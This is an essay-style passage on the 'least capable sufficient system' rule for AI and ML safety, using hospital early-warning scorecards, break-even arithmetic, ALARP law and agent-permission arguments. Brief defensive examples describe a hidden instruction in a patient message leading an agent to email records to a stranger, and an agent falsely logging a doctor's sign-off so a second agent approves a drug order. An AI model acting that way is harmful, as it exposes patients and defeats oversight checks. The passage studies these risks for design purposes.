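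Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006), in *The Rule of Least Power*, apply the idea to computer languages on the web. For example, anyone can write a program to average or plot a weather service's readings if they are published as a plain table. If the service instead publishes a program that draws an animated map, other software usually can't work out what the program will do without running it. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn therefore recommend the least powerful language that suits the purpose. They also warn that if a language is too weak, programmers add clumsy workarounds that make the result more complicated.

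Safety researchers later brought these ideas to machine learning. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles into four groups: removing hazards, leaving a margin, failing safely, and procedures such as training and audits. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) looks for a machine learning equivalent of each group. To remove hazards, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) recommends using inputs that actually cause the outcome and interpretable models, in which people can find and delete harmful patterns. Both are meant to minimise uncertainty about how the model will behave, even though they may make it less accurate on ordinary tests.

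Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed a version of this rule for a hypothetical AI with human-level ability across most fields. Arbital's *Minimality principle* concerns the first such system and calls for minimising dangerous thinking rather than actions that look risky. For example, the AI might normally search for solutions within one field, such as chemistry, and need its operators' permission to combine strategies from every field at once.

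Several of these writers offer a default rather than a strict rule. Saltzer and Schroeder say that their principles "serve best as warnings", so a designer who breaks one should check whether the breach matters. None of the principles is a reason to choose a method merely because it is classical, so they would give little support for choosing boosted trees.

### Two versions of the rule

The least capable sufficient system is the one with the least capability that meets the task's stated requirement. The weak form of the rule is to choose the simpler of two systems that meet the requirement and perform equally well. The strong form is to choose the simplest system that meets the requirement, even if another performs better.

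Suppose a hospital requires an early warning system to catch at least 75% of the patients who deteriorate, with a fixed number of false alarms. A scorecard catches 78% and a deep network catches 80%. Under the strong form, the hospital uses the scorecard. The weak form doesn't apply, because the systems don't perform equally well. If the hospital had required 79%, only the network would qualify under either form.

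Rudin suggests banning black boxes where an interpretable model does equally well. This is a weak form of the rule, in which "simpler" means "readable". Varshney and Alemzadeh are closer to the strong form, since they would trade some accuracy for a model that people can inspect. Least privilege usually involves no such trade, because removing a permission that a program never uses doesn't make the program worse at its job. This may be why the principle is so widely accepted.

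### The case for the rule

A less capable system has fewer ways to surprise its users. Suppose a clinic wants to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. A small classifier can only give one of those two answers. An AI agent that can also read records and send emails could do the same job, but a message might contain a hidden instruction to email someone's records to a stranger, and the agent might follow it. Attackers could try to fool the classifier too, but they could only make it sort messages incorrectly.

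Organisations that give advice on AI agents have adopted this argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents. The security organisation OWASP has a related principle, "least agency", under which agents get only the autonomy they need (TechRepublic, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*). *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) goes further, proposing that high-risk tools be hidden from an agent until its task requires them and it is authorised to use them.

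Low capability also makes it easier to argue that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts two arguments a developer might make. The first is that the system couldn't cause serious harm however people modified or used it. The second is that it could, but restrictions prevent it. The second argument fails if someone removes the restrictions or steals the model, so the developer has to show that neither will happen.

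These arguments support choosing less capable systems, but not systems whose workings people can read. Like NEWS, DeepCARS, the network that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs, can't take actions such as sending emails, so the arguments give a hospital no reason to prefer NEWS to DeepCARS. They do give it a reason to prefer either one to an AI agent with access to the whole records system.

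Readable models are also easier to audit, and their failures are often predictable. The original NEWS gave misleading points to every patient with a low oxygen target, so staff could learn when to distrust the score. A neural network might make a similar error only for certain combinations of age, pulse and blood pressure, and staff would have trouble seeing the pattern.

### A break-even calculation

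The strong form of the rule has a drawback whenever the simpler system is less accurate. Suppose 500 of the hospital's 10,000 patients deteriorate in a year. The network catches 80% of them, or 400, and the scorecard catches 78%, or 390, so choosing the scorecard means missing 10 more patients.

Now suppose the network might have a hidden fault that would make it miss another 200. If the chance of such a fault is *p*, the fault adds 200*p* missed patients on average. The scorecard is the better choice when 200*p* is greater than 10, which means when *p* is above 5%. More generally,

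break-even chance = extra patients the simple system misses ÷ extra patients the fault would miss

The answer changes a lot with the inputs.

| Situation | Extra misses with the scorecard | Extra misses if the network is faulty | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Scorecard catches 79.5% | 2.5 | 200 | 1.25% |
| Scorecard catches 75% | 25 | 200 | 12.5% |
| Fault makes the network miss everyone | 10 | 400 | 2.5% |
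| Fault affects only a small group | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Staff find and fix the fault after three months | 10 | 50 | 20% |

If the two systems catch equally many patients, the break-even chance of a hidden fault is zero, so any risk of one favours the scorecard. This is the weak form of the rule. If the fault would cause fewer than 10 extra misses, the network is better on average even if it certainly has the fault.

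The last row shows that a hospital that monitors the network for faults can tolerate a higher chance that the network has one. For example, the hospital could run the scorecard alongside the network and investigate when the two disagree more often than usual.

The calculation also assumes that the scorecard has no hidden faults, but NEWS shows that scorecards can have them. If the scorecard had a 3% chance of an equally harmful fault, it would be the better choice only if the network's chance were above 8%. The calculation leaves out money and staff time.

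Averages also don't show how bad the worst case could be. Suppose 40 such hospitals all use the same network, and the chance of the fault is exactly 5%. Choosing the scorecard would mean 400 extra missed patients for certain, while choosing the network would mean a 95% chance of no extra misses and a 5% chance of 8,000. The averages are equal, but a health service that especially wanted to avoid a disaster would choose the scorecard. Forty hospitals with separately developed networks would be less likely to fail together.

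### Why the chance of a fault is hard to know

A hospital might try to estimate *p* from the record of similar models. By the same reasoning as the rule of 3, it would need to find 59 comparable models with no serious hidden fault before it could be 95% confident that *p* is below 5%. If it found only 20, *p* could still be almost 14%. The hospital would also have to decide which models are comparable and rule out faults in them that nobody has noticed.

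Ordinary accuracy tests don't solve this problem, because the test data may contain the same misleading pattern as the training data, as with asthma in the pneumonia records.

An audit can help, but its value depends on which faults it can find. Suppose a hospital believes that 100 of every 1,000 networks like its own have a serious fault. At that rate, the scorecard is the better choice. The hospital then has an AI system audit its network. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra's audits found the planted error about 96% of the time. If audits were equally good at finding real faults and never failed a sound model, they would catch 96 of the 100 faulty networks. Only 4 of the 904 networks that passed would be faulty, or about 0.4%, so the hospital should choose its network if it passes.

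But GPT-6 Astra knew which kinds of error to look for. If half of the faulty networks had a kind of fault that the audit didn't cover, it would catch only 48 of them. Of the 952 networks that passed, 52 would be faulty, or about 5.5%, and the scorecard would still be slightly better. So the decision depends on how many faults are of a kind nobody has thought of, which no test can measure directly.

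Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, distinguishes uncertainty from risk. A roulette player faces risk because she knows the odds, while an engineer with complex new software faces uncertainty because nobody has good figures for failures they haven't foreseen. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculations show that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved. He argues that a good engineer should include them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong.

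This supports the strong form less than it seems to. Lifeboats cost money but don't make the ship more likely to sink, whereas replacing the network with the scorecard means missing 10 more patients every year. A closer equivalent of a lifeboat is a backup rule that alerts a nurse to any extreme reading, whatever the network's score. The hospital could then keep the network's extra accuracy and limit the harm from a fault, though there would be some extra alarms.

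### Who decides what is sufficient?

The strong form of the rule requires deciding what is sufficient, which is partly a value judgement. A hospital that requires 75% has decided that missing 125 of 500 patients is acceptable, and the patients might disagree. A manager can also choose the requirement to get a preferred system, setting it at 78% for the scorecard or 79% for the network.

Defenders of the rule can reply that every choice of system involves this judgement, and that a written requirement at least lets other people challenge it. That is a good reply if the hospital asks patients and staff what they would accept, and sets the requirement before it tests the systems. A hospital that sets the requirement after testing can use the rule to justify almost any choice.

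A fixed requirement can also hold back progress, because people tend to base it on what current tools can do. A weather service that had defined "sufficient" as matching its older physics-based models would have had no reason to adopt the networks that now predict hurricane tracks better. The service could raise the requirement when a better system appears, but if it did so every time, only the best system would be sufficient, and the strong form would no longer favour simplicity. It would need a way to decide which improvements are large enough to justify raising the requirement.

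### Capability has no single scale

Ranking systems from least to most capable is often impossible. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue and the cardiac arrest network DeepCARS can't perform each other's tasks. Size is a poor guide too, since the ACAS Xu networks for avoiding collisions were far smaller than the table they replaced but much harder to verify.

Chemical engineers have the same difficulty. Hendershot explains that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to particular hazards, and that reducing one may increase another. For example, a factory might replace a flammable solvent with a nonflammable one that is poisonous to breathe.

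A poor measure of simplicity can make a complex system look simple. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes that designers minimise the number of settings a system needs, as long as it still meets its performance and reliability limits. The count includes the settings of the procedure that produced the system, such as a foundation model's pretraining. Without these, a tabular foundation model with default settings might seem simpler than a logistic regression, for which an analyst has to choose the inputs and the penalty.

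Designers can avoid much of the confusion by stating which property they need. An engineer who has to prove that a cart will always stop in time needs a verifiable controller, even if no one can read it. A parole board that has to explain its decisions needs a readable score. Someone worried about a hijacked agent should limit its permissions, and replacing its neural network with boosted trees wouldn't help.

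### Simple parts can make a complex whole

A boosted tree model can be complex even though each of its trees is simple. The same can happen when an organisation connects many small systems, each with few permissions. Suppose one AI agent in a hospital can order drugs and write in a shared log, and another reads the log and approves any order that a doctor has signed off. Neither agent can both order and approve, but if the first falsely writes in the log that a doctor has signed off, the second will approve the order.

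In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is not enough for AI agents because they can combine their permissions to do something that none of them may do alone. He proposes mapping which agents can influence which others. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the possible influence is above a chosen threshold and either the first can write something the second reads or the two can message each other. A computer then searches the map for chains of arrows that would let agents combine permissions in this way.

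The number of possible connections between agents grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. So a hospital that replaces one large system with 20 small ones may find each of them easier to check but the whole harder. The rule still makes sense if designers apply it to the whole system, including the connections, but then they lose some of the convenience of checking one small part at a time.

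### Competitors may not hold back

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't stick to limited systems even if those systems are safer. He distinguishes tools, which give people information, from agents, which act on their own. His first argument is that agents have an economic advantage. In high-speed share trading, if a person's approval takes half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed. A rival that removes the person can trade much faster.

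Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and how long to spend on a problem. A medical trial that adapts as results come in can often reach an answer with fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. And an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

Most of this concerns how much authority people give an AI, not which kind of model they use. A deep network that only scores patients is a tool in Branwen's sense, just as a scorecard is. But he adds that although linear models may be extremely safe and predictable, it would be hopeless to expect everyone to use them instead of neural networks.

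The argument is strongest where speed decides who wins and no authority can enforce rules on all the competitors, as in trading or war. It is weaker in hospitals and aviation. Every airline in a country has to follow the same safety rules, so none can gain an advantage by ignoring them. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. He is also predicting what people will do, so even if he is right, a hospital that can choose a simpler system may still have good reason to do so.

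Yudkowsky's version of the rule already takes competitors into account. Under the minimality principle, the first highly advanced AI has to be capable enough to stop rival AIs built soon afterwards from destroying the world, so "sufficient" could mean very powerful. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for his book with Nate Soares, argues, much as Branwen does, that AI companies build agents because their customers want them.

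### Comparison with "as low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law handles some of these problems better by requiring employers to reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the test from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it prevented five bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

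ALARP and the strong form can lead to opposite decisions, because ALARP minimises risk, while the strong form minimises capability once a system is safe enough. A hospital following the strong form could choose the scorecard because 78% meets its requirement. Under ALARP, it would have to consider whether the network would reduce the risk further at a reasonable cost.

Suppose the network costs £350,000 a year more than the scorecard, and the hospital values each avoided miss at £20,000. If the network has no hidden fault, it avoids 10 misses, worth £200,000, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the cost can exceed the benefit. HSE has no formula for by how much, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis describes rules of thumb from nuclear safety, which allow costs of up to twice the benefit for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. With a factor of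 two, the hospital would have to accept a cost of up to £400,000, so it should buy the network.

If the chance of the hidden fault were 4%, the fault would add an average of 8 misses, so the network would avoid only 2 overall, worth £40,000. With a factor of two, the hospital would not have to spend more than £80,000, so it could keep the scorecard. With a factor of ten, the limit would again be £400,000, and the hospital should buy the network. If the chance were above 5%, the network would increase the average number of misses, and the hospital would have no reason under ALARP to buy it at any price.

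Under ALARP, the hospital therefore still has to estimate the chance of a fault. HSE wants employers to vary their uncertain inputs and see whether the conclusion changes, especially if they are arguing that a safety measure isn't worth its cost. Here, it is unclear whether the hospital has to justify not buying the network, because the network is the safety measure, or giving up the scorecard, because the scorecard is a measure against hidden faults.

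ALARP offers a way to revise what counts as sufficient. Employers should review new safety measures from time to time, but they don't have to adopt the best available one if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A standard also doesn't become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. A hospital could treat its choice of early warning system the same way, reconsidering every few years whether the network's extra accuracy now justifies its cost and risks.

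In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about hearing damage in clothing factories, Lord Mance criticised the test's requirement of gross disproportion as an unjustified addition to the wording of the law. HSE still used the requirement in guidance updated in 2023. If courts compared costs and benefits without favouring safety, the hospital in the example could keep the scorecard even if it were sure the network had no hidden fault.
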